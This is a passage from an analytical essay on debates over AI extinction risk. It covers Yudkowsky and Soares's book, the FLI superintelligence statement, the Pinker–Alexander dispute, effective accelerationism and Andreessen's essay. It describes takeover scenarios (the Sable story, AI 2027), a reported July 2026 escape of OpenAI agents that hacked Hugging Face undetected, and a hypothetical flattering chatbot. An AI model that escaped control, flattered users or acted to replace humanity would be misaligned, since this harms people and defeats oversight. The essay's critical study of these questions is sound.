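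The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. A good player can beat Stockfish if the program starts with enough pieces missing, and humans would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the switches. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the most hostile of the reviews, objects that the book assumes its conclusion in its definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit, because if superintelligence means being better than people at everything, including war and persuasion, then a human defeat follows almost from the definition. But the definition doesn't settle whether anyone will build such a thing, or how large a handicap it could overcome.

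Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator, thinks no single AI could get far enough ahead to win. He calls AI a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, and he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" (Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*). In the same conversation he gives a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one by then, so his estimate of zero depends partly on what he counts as doom. Competition between AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs were on people's side, and several superintelligences could find it easier to make a deal with one another than with us.

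### There is no second try

Yudkowsky had already argued in Time that engineers would get no chance to learn from a failure with superhuman AI. The book adds that practising on weaker systems doesn't solve this problem, since those systems are safe only because they are too weak to take over. Engineers will eventually have to trust their methods with a system that could. The book compares this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't send a mechanic to repair after launch.

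The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman replies that a long series of lesser failures would come first. "Bad things can happen without it being extinction," he says in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, "and then we get an opportunity to stop things." Liron Shapira, who hosts the debates and shares the authors' fears, answers that he doesn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button. The events of 2026 give each of them some support. OpenAI announced in September that it would withhold its latest model for safety reasons, as Singal reports. But when its own agents escaped in July, it didn't notice until the victim told it, so it could not have stopped them in time.

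The disagreement is about how quickly AI systems will improve. If they improve gradually, people will see many partial failures, and what they learn from one system will mostly apply to the next. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts even slower change. If recursive self-improvement takes a system from harmless to unstoppable in a few weeks, people will have learned much less from earlier failures. Neither side can rule out the other's scenario, whether Korman's gradual improvement or Yudkowsky and Soares's sudden jump.

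### How likely is the whole argument?

An argument with several uncertain steps is less likely to be right than any one of them. Suppose a reader finds each of the five premises fairly convincing and gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. The reader agrees with the authors at every step and still thinks that everyone will probably survive. The result is very sensitive to the starting figure:

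| Chance of each premise | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

The certainty in the book's title is therefore justified only if every premise is nearly certain. In the essay *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, one critic jokes about a rebuttal whose title would include "Low Odds Anyone Dies" and mention serious challenges that need global cooperation.

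Yudkowsky has a general reply to this kind of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that splitting a claim into steps tends to make the combined probability too low. People feel immodest giving any step 98 per cent, even when the evidence warrants it, so each extra step lowers the total more than it should. They also forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, and his chances in the fifth should be well above even. Similarly, if an AI had already defeated every attempt to control its goals, that would be a reason to think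 it could defeat people in a conflict.

The bias can be used in either direction. A critic could tell a story of survival in five steps, give each step a probability of 80 per cent, and get 33 per cent for survival. The probabilities from the two stories would then add up to only about two thirds, even though people must either survive or not.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities also covers only one route to the outcome. If there were three independent ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 33 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 70 per cent. But real routes would not be independent, because most require an AI whose goals its makers failed to fix. If all three routes share the first two premises, at 80 per cent each, and differ only in the last three, the combined figure falls to about 57 per cent. It cannot exceed 64 per cent, the chance that both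 shared premises are true.

These replies show that 33 per cent may be too low, but not that the right figure is near 100. Anyone arguing for a figure that high still has to defend 99 per cent for each premise or describe enough independent routes, and the objections to the third and fifth premises seem too strong for that.

### How the book persuades

The title leaves out the conditions that the book attaches to its prediction. Mowshowitz restores them in his favourable *Book Review* and says that he would add "probably" before "dies". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the same argument, is also more cautious than the book's title. Its authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, and it calls extinction the "expected outcome" and says that AI research is "likely" to cause it.

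The book is deliberately blunt. In his *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a long quarrel over tactics. One side thinks that cautious language keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might rise up against AI if somebody stated the case plainly. Alexander notes that each side honestly believes its message and also thinks it is the better publicity. Certainty helps an advocate because a reader who accepts the title has no reason to weigh the danger against benefits such as cures for disease, as a reader who accepts a 10 per cent risk still might. But it also makes the whole claim easier to discredit, since one weak premise is enough.

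Yudkowsky and Soares justify their confidence by arguing that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the details are not. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in an ice cube dropped into hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. Similarly, they decline to say when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill us, and claim to know only that it would. The comparison assumes what they need to prove, because we know that ice melts from seeing it happen many times, and we have no such experience with superintelligence.

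Much of the book consists of parables. In one, intelligent birds care deeply about having the correct number of stones in their nests and find it hard to believe that other minds wouldn't. The point is that human values might look as arbitrary to an AI as the birds' values look to us. The parable explains an unfamiliar idea well and weakens the assumption that any intelligent being would share our morals, but it can't show which values a trained AI will have.

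The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable. It escapes from the company that made it, engineers a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on its help, and finally uses up the planet. The authors say that real events would go differently, but the story makes the outcome easier to imagine, and people tend to think an event is more likely when they can picture it. However, each added detail makes a story less probable, just as five premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them.

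To prevent extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would bar anyone from running more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also outlaw the publication of research that makes AI more efficient, and they repeat Yudkowsky's 2023 call for states to bomb rogue data centres if necessary. In Entman's terms, this drastic remedy completes the frame. It is also oddly hopeful, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still decide not to.

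### How reviewers received it

The book became a bestseller, according to Singal. Several of its most critical reviewers took the danger seriously. Mowshowitz thought it the best long explanation of why everyone would die if superintelligence were built. Transformer's *Book Review* said that it should be a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader on an effective altruist forum had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail, but found "a completely abstract argument". Reason magazine dismissed the case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

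The most useful of these complaints is that the general argument is too abstract. It applies to any superintelligence with the wrong goals, so readers can learn little from it about the systems that companies train. Readers who wanted to know whether a particular safety method would fail needed evidence that a parable can't provide.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement that does not depend on the book's premises. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly reach a consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". The full text appears in the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

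The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton, and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center is an ally of the organisers, but the claim is believable. The number of signatories later reached 71,390, according to the Future of Life Institute.

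People this different could join together because the preamble gives many reasons to sign. It lists economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security and, last, human extinction. A trade unionist worried about wages and a pastor worried about human dignity could sign without believing that AI will kill anyone. The signatures are therefore evidence of broad opposition to a race for superintelligence, but not of how many signatories accept the extinction warning.

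The first condition puts the burden of proof on the builders, whereas the 2023 pause letter asked only for a six-month pause. Under the second, the public could refuse even a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe, for instance because it would leave people with nothing to do. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't support this second condition, since they object that superintelligence would kill people, not that the public hasn't agreed to it. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

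The statement is more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction risk because it proposes a prohibition. But it doesn't specify how a regulator would recognise that someone was developing superintelligence before they had succeeded, who would enforce the prohibition in a country that rejected it, or how much agreement counts as a consensus. If Yann LeCun and a few hundred colleagues declared a system safe while Hinton and a few hundred others disagreed, the requirement for scientific consensus would presumably not be met, and the prohibition could last indefinitely.

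### Pinker against Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate because he was tired of hearing people with his views called paranoid. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and defended his ideas in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter, and Pinker answered at much greater length in November. Alexander is a moderate by the standards of this section, since his estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three.

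Pinker objects that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had made similar points in emails that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, where he complained that people treat intelligence as a magic potion.

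Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a spoof paper from 2017 that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Finally, he points out that Pinker doubted in 2023 that the technology would "improve exponentially", at a time when chatbots failed simple puzzles that their successors solved.

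Alexander has the better argument in the first half of this exchange. If one system is better than another at nearly everything, it is reasonable to call it more intelligent. His evidence is weaker against Pinker's second point, because a system with excellent test scores may still have to wait months for the results of a biology experiment. Such delays wouldn't make superintelligence impossible, but they could slow it enough to give people a second try.

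*Motives.* Pinker also argues that stories like that of the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, including us, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"). LeCun made the same argument in 2023, and it still doesn't answer the warning about an indifferent AI. Pinker is more convincing on the story's second assumption, that an AI would pursue one goal fanatically and ignore everything else its makers wanted. Today's systems generally understand that a request for paperclips is not a request to kill people. The question behind the book's second premise is whether they would always act on that understanding.

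Pinker's third argument is that AI depends on chips and electricity that humans supply, which gives humans some protection. Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply voluntarily. Both positions appear in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, so the wording may be a little unfair to both men.

Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In the version he quotes, a superintelligence first cures most diseases and ends poverty, then covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, and only after that kills everyone with biological weapons. Pinker quotes the passage to show how far-fetched such forecasts are, and the detail about drones hunting down survivors supports him. But the passage also gives a reason to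 doubt his point about electricity, because the AI waits to kill people until it no longer needs them.

In the November essay Pinker observes that the scenario gave 2027 as the single most likely year, which was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that the median estimates were later. According to Robbins, he calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". The phrase suits numbers that have no past cases to support them. But Pinker also calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", which implies a very low probability, and there may be too little evidence for that estimate if there is too little for 25 per cent.

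Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether AI systems can suffer. Pinker calls concern for them "depraved". Alexander points to a "pain vector", a pattern in a model's internal numbers that researchers associate with pain, and compares the sceptics to surgeons who used to operate on infants without anaesthetic. Whether AI can suffer matters for how people should treat it, but has little bearing on extinction, since a system that feels nothing could still be dangerous.

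Alexander accuses Pinker of spreading personal attacks, such as the suggestion that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally. Pinker denies this and says that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander concedes that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but says he wanted one because he considers Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their disagreement suggests. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal liability and human control. Alexander wants better alignment research and international agreements to slow AI down. Robbins says both men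 think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned, although she also reports that Alexander would permanently prohibit minds smarter than ours if alignment research failed. Pinker trusts safety engineering to keep up as the systems improve, but Alexander fears it will stop working at the point where a mistake can no longer be corrected.

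## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Pinker and Alexander disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, but both think extinction would be a disaster. Some founders of effective accelerationism were less attached to the human form. They argued that physics favours the spread of intelligence, human or not, through the universe, and that people should help it spread. Many people who later put "e/acc" in their online profiles just wanted faster technological progress and fewer rules.

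### From pseudonymous accounts to profile names

E/acc grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice chat, early in the Covid pandemic. Many participants worked for big technology companies that they found timid, and they used pseudonyms so they could complain without getting into trouble at work, according to The New Atlantis. One of them called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon. He announced the movement in May 2022, in what he admits was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Several users asked what e/acc was, and Timnit Gebru, who later criticised the pause letter from a position opposed to e/acc's, called its members "absolutely bonkers". The name parodies effective altruism, many of whose members had come to see AI as a possible cause of extinction.

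Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that he opened the account to speak without being answerable for everything he said, and found that guarding his speech had also narrowed his thinking. Around the start of 2022, he thought pessimism about technology was spreading like a virus, so he decided to "engineer a movement of viral optimism" to counter it. He left his job, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on computer chips. He founded Extropic, which designs hardware for AI, so he had a commercial interest in rapid AI development as well as a philosophical one.

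Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* ended his anonymity on 1 December 2023. The magazine's reporters matched details Jezos had revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon. They also had a forensic specialist compare recordings of the two voices, who found it 2,954,870 times more likely that the speaker was Verdon than anyone else. Verdon then confirmed it. Forbes justified identifying him by citing his growing influence. Verdon objected that he had only just reached 50,000 followers, and that the AI companies he had accused of seeking regulatory capture would now know where to apply pressure. He had a point that critics of powerful companies need protection, but readers of an account that campaigns against AI regulation also have good reason to want to know that its owner runs an AI company.

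By then the label had spread well beyond its inventors, mostly because supporters could join just by typing "e/acc" after their name on Twitter. The New Atlantis counts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among the technology figures drawn to the movement, some of whom added the label to their profiles. In *The Automation Race*, the columnist Roose describes a party in San Francisco in November 2023 where the musician Grimes played to hundreds of people under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Another sign showed a diagram of a neural network with the motto "Come and Take It", which American gun owners use to oppose confiscation. Sam Altman joked to Jezos on Twitter, "you cannot out-accelerate me."

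The jokes were deliberate. Verdon told the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White that anyone trying to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. A joke is easy to repeat, and it protects the person who makes it, since a critic who argues with a meme looks humourless and the joker can always claim not to have meant it. But the joking also makes it hard to tell what supporters believe. In one informal Twitter poll, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. Grimes had warned the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and could provoke the regulation they opposed. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, argues that e/acc and effective altruism both offer an easy way to brand oneself as "a deep-thinking do-gooder". That is probably fair for many of the people who put e/acc in their profile names,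 but the founders did write down a doctrine.

### From heat to capitalism

The most systematic statement of effective accelerationism is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in the Beff Jezos newsletter in July 2022. It consists of short points that use terms from physics, biology and engineering, and each point depends on the ones before it.

The argument starts with the origin of life. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Using it spreads the energy through the surroundings as heat, which increases entropy, a measure of that spreading. Following the physicist Jeremy England, the founders claim that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture free energy and use it, increasing entropy, a process called dissipative adaptation. Living things do this better than rocks and make copies of themselves that do the same, so the founders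 treat Darwinian evolution as a special case of the physical principle.

They describe intelligence as a faster form of the same adaptation. A species may need thousands of generations to evolve a better way of getting food, but an animal that can recognise patterns may find one in an afternoon. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

The founders then extend the argument to states and companies, which they call "meta-organisms" that compete for resources as animals do. If one steelmaker finds a way to use half as much coal, it can undercut its rivals, and investors will move their money to it. The economy as a whole then uses energy better, although no single person worked out what everyone should do. In this sense the founders call capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Nick Land.

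The founders conclude from this that governments should interfere as little as possible. Competition needs variance, meaning that people try many different things, and central control tends to suppress it. Regulators work from simplified models of society, and information loses accuracy on its way up to them. If the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system suffers. The founders think even total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because a complex society's behavior can't be captured by any model that humans can understand.

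E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation capture energy on ever larger scales. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and the founders think that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach it. They therefore declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" (flesh and blood as the material of minds).

### What England's work supports

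England studies matter that an outside source of energy keeps driving, as sunlight drives a leaf. His work builds on results in statistical physics that relate the probability of a process to the heat it releases. In simplified form:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A molecular process that releases heat equal to 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse, so a process that releases a lot of heat is practically irreversible. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), England used a relation of this kind to calculate the least heat that something must release when it copies itself. He later proposed that driven matter might come to look suited to its surroundings through dissipative adaptation. If the particles happen to reach an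 arrangement that absorbs energy well, the heat they release in doing so makes the change hard to reverse.

This is a serious idea about how lifelike order could arise, but the founders of e/acc claim much more. The formula compares a process with its reverse, whereas the founders use it to compare different futures and say that the universe "exponentially favors" those in which matter turns more free energy into entropy. That doesn't follow, because the chance of reaching a future also depends on how easily matter can get there. A full petrol tank would release a lot of heat if it burned, but without a spark it can stand for years. England's equations allow for such barriers, and he proposed a tendency that some driven systems may show, not a law that the universe produces entropy as fast as it can.

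His theory is also about physical systems such as collections of molecules. It doesn't imply that a country that burns more fuel will outlast its rivals, or that markets adapt better than government ministries. Those claims may be true, but they need evidence from history and economics.

Entropy is a strange measure of success. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass, which is true, but a forest fire also produces heat much faster than a forest does. He could reply that a civilisation keeps finding new fuel and so will burn more in the long run. The founders instead switch from entropy to utility. At the start of the *Notes*, they describe matter turning free energy into entropy, but by the time they reach the "will of the universe", they describe civilisation turning it into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity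 that anyone can in principle measure, whereas utility depends on what somebody finds useful. The founders therefore draw conclusions about utility from physics that is about entropy.

### What Fisher's theorem rewards

The founders support their claim about variance by citing the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem relates how fast selection raises a population's average fitness to how much fitness varies within the population. Fitness here means the rate at which individuals leave offspring.

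Suppose half of a population has fitness 1.0 and the other half 1.2, so the average is 1.1. Each half is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance, which is the average squared distance, is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the next generation the fitter half makes up 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or about 54.5 per cent, of the population. This raises the average to about 1.109, an increase of roughly 0.009. Dividing the variance by the original average fitness, 0.01 / 1.1, gives the same result. If everyone had fitness 1.1, the variance would be zero and the average would not rise.

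The founders are right about this much. A population in which everyone is alike can't improve by selection, and the same is roughly true of an industry in which every company does the same thing. But the calculation looks less favourable to them after more generations, if the offspring are exact copies of their parents and no new types appear:

| Generation | Share of the faster type | Average fitness | Variance |
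|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.109 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.172 | 0.0048 |
| 30 | 99.6% | 1.199 | 0.0002 |

Selection reduces the variance it depends on. In biology, mutation replenishes it. In a market, new companies may add variance, but a winner can also buy its rivals or price them out. Someone who values variance would then have a reason to want a competition authority, which is a form of top-down control. The founders treat free competition and variance as if they always went together.

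A larger difficulty is that the theorem describes the success of whatever reproduces faster, not whether that success is good. Suppose there are two chatbots, one candid and one flattering, and the flattering one gains users 20 per cent faster each month. The arithmetic is the same, and after 30 months almost everyone is using the flatterer. "Average fitness" has gone up, but the users may be worse off. Fast-dividing cells in a tumour also have high fitness in Fisher's sense, so people still have to decide whether they want more of whatever reproduces faster.

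### From what nature favours to what people should want

Even if the physics were right and the universe favoured civilisations that use more and more energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should try to build one. The philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how. The *Notes* make this jump with the phrase "will of the universe". When physicists say that nature favours an outcome, they mean only that it is more probable, which doesn't imply that the universe wants it or that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

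A reader illustrated the objection in a comment under the *Notes*. Your mother has cancer, and her doctor could treat it, but he says this would be wrong because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining how nitrogen circulates. His explanation may be accurate, but it gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

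E/acc has a partial answer. According to the movement's manifesto, as quoted by the writer Michelle Santiago Cortés, nobody can halt technocapitalism, and "going back is not an option". If that were true, arguing about whether to stop would be a waste of time, but it wouldn't make the result good. People still go to the doctor even though everyone dies eventually, because it matters to them whether they die at 50 or at 90.

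The answer also conflicts with the movement's reason for existing, since nobody needs to campaign for acceleration if it can't be stopped. Verdon fears that pessimism will do harm. He calls the "doom mindset" hyperstitious, meaning that holding the belief makes it more likely to come true. He must therefore think that people can slow civilisation down or speed it up, so they can reasonably ask which they prefer. A commenter on *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that altruists and regulators are products of nature too, which suggests that if the universe has a will, it also wanted the people e/acc opposes.

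Some defences of growth avoid Hume's objection. Verdon told Fridman that people cooperate more when an economy is growing than when they have to split a shrinking pie. That may well be right, and it counts in favour of growth for anyone who values cooperation. The *Notes* contain another such argument, which begins "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". The argument is reasonable in this conditional form, because someone who wants as much intelligence as possible has a reason to welcome machines that think. But that goal is a value readers may not share, and it does not follow from the laws of thermodynamics.

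### The everyday version

Most people who liked e/acc probably never worried about the argument from physics. The New Atlantis quotes an anonymous supporter whose whole creed is "just build", whether the result is a family, a start-up or a spaceship. Roose writes that supporters oppose regulation and want companies to release AI software openly, so that a few large corporations can't control it. Someone can hold all of these views without having heard of Jeremy England, and the views could still be right if the physics is wrong.

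The everyday version has good arguments. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can collect what millions of people each know about their own work. The *Notes* repeat this point in engineering language, and it is the best thing in them. Established companies can also help to write rules that keep out newcomers. Delay can also harm people, such as patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year sooner. The Spanish technology site Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* ("Rationalists, effective altruists and accelerationists") illustrates another argument with a car heading for a bend in fog. The accelerationist thinks that the cliff beyond the bend is imaginary and that a Chinese car will overtake anyone who brakes.

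These arguments work best where failures are small and separate. If one of a hundred restaurants serves bad food, it closes, its customers eat elsewhere, and the other owners learn something. Competition is useful there because the other restaurants survive the mistake. It is much less useful if one company's mistake can harm people who never dealt with it, as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory would. Open release has a similar problem, because a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about whether people would get a second try after a serious failure, which can't be determined from entropy or Fisher's theorem.

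Critics from the left doubt that the movement ever offered more than its everyday version. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a blogger who writes about older forms of accelerationism, calls e/acc "rubbish" and a rebranding of neoliberal market optimism for the age of AI. Rebranded market optimism is a fair description of e/acc's politics, but it leaves out the movement's hope for a successor to the human species, which few defenders of free trade have shared.

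### Why a post-human ending is hard to sell

Mother Jones quotes an early text in which the movement promises to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms and silicon-based awareness". Roose commented that most people "want to keep the life-forms we already have". He also quoted Peter Park, an AI researcher and safety campaigner, who called e/acc a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI".

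The founders don't say that machines should kill anyone. A post-human future could arrive gradually and by choice, as people merged with machines or had non-biological successors. Both Jezos and Bayeslord have said they support work on alignment. The *Notes* present attachment to the human form as a prejudice like the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and point out that humans wouldn't exist if earlier species had stopped evolution. But those species had no choice, and many of them are extinct. A parent who hears the argument is more likely to identify with them than with whatever replaced them.

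Political movements usually promise their supporters something, such as higher wages or safer streets, but the cosmic version of e/acc offers most of its benefits to beings that don't exist yet and asks living people to regard their own replacement as progress. It also makes the extinction warning more believable, because those who welcome the replacement of humanity by AI and those who warn against it both take the possibility seriously. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses the movement of putting a supposedly inevitable technology above human dignity. The charge fits e/acc's talk of the "will of the universe" much better than its "just build" message.

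The founders reassure readers that the future will not belong to "zombies", machines that are clever but feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this. Chess programs can beat every human player, yet hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. If unconscious machines were cheaper and just as capable, natural selection would favour them.

An advocate who wants public support therefore has good reason to keep the optimism without the cosmology. Andreessen named Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his October 2023 manifesto, but he argued for technology on the grounds that it benefits people.

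### The movement in 2026

*The slow death of the accelerationist*, written in 2026, says e/acc is "for the most part, dead" and hardly mentioned on Twitter anymore. It puts the movement's peak in the summer of 2024 and attributes the decline to status, since believing in AI no longer set a person apart once everybody agreed that AI mattered. The technology also became ordinary, and it brought a flood of mediocre apps and anxiety about jobs. The commenter who pointed out that regulators are natural offers a simpler explanation, that e/acc wanted an unregulated technology industry and largely got one.

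Both explanations are plausible, though neither is supported by figures. The second fits American politics better than it fits the AI companies. Xataka credits David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, with bringing accelerationist ideas into the White House. But Altman, who had joked about out-accelerating Jezos, agreed in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down, Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*.

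Another forum post, *what is up with e acc*, questions whether e/acc was ever much of a movement. Its author had met about three effective accelerationists, each with unusual views, and had heard supporters claim both that AI will be powerful enough to replace us and that it will be too ordinary to be dangerous. The post suggests that e/acc survives partly because its opponents find it infuriating and because journalists need someone colourful to put opposite the people who warn of extinction. About three people is a small sample, and several hundred attended the 2023 party. But the point about journalists is a good one. According to the post, the documentary *The AI Doc* gave Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist.

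Verdon still uses the label. In 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin as the representative of e/acc, and he appeared as its founder on the physicist Hsu's podcast. About 23 minutes of the episode, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, covered the "physics framework". It is harder to tell who has dropped the label, because people adopted it by adding a few characters to their profiles and could delete them without announcing that they had changed their minds.

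Writers who call themselves accelerationists no longer necessarily favor going as fast as possible. In September 2026, after the AI companies called for a slowdown, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) used the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to defend the slower pace on accelerationist grounds.

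## Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and Buterin's reply

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wanted technology to advance quickly, as the effective accelerationists did, but he argued for speed for the sake of people who are already alive. He made this case in an essay on AI in June 2023 and in a manifesto on technology in general that October. Vitalik Buterin replied in November with a version of techno-optimism that treats AI as an exception.

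### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published the June essay a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that AI should improve almost everything because it adds to human intelligence. He notes that more intelligent people tend to do better at school, at work and in health, and that human intelligence produced medicine, law and modern living standards. He predicts a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster wage growth, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will make better decisions. In critical notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs objects that countries at war often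 want to kill people, and that a clever adviser would help them do it. Andreessen does list misuse among the risks, but he considers only the uses he likes when he forecasts the benefits.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people own and control, and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". Yudkowsky and Soares's answer about Stockfish applies here too, since the chess program beats people without being alive. Jacobs also points out that Andreessen describes the AI tutor as "infinitely compassionate" and then, a few pages later, insists that AI is only mathematics. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" describes the tutor's behaviour, not its feelings, but he would then have to give up the toaster argument, because the extinction warning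 requires only an AI that behaves as if it had goals.

Andreessen's argument is stronger when he asks what evidence would prove the warning false, which its supporters have struggled to answer. His own claim that people control AI "like any other technology" is easier to test. The events of July 2026 count against it, because OpenAI owned the agents that hacked Hugging Face but was not controlling them.

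### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with what economists call the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory. When the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the law because they thought drink was destroying society, and smugglers grew rich because the law had closed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress passed it in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger.

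The theory explains how a bad rule can have honest supporters, and it gives legislators a good reason to ask who would profit from a licence for powerful AI models. Critics have since made a similar charge against companies that warn about their own products. But the theory can't show whether a rule is bad. Smoke alarm makers, for example, profit from laws that require the alarms, which still save lives.

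Andreessen, too, may sincerely believe in progress and be protecting his investments at the same time, since his firm invests in AI start-ups. He counts as a bootlegger anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic", which makes the category very wide. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offers as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. Discrediting them because they are paid would discredit everyone who studies the dangers of AI for a living.

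### How the Manifesto persuades

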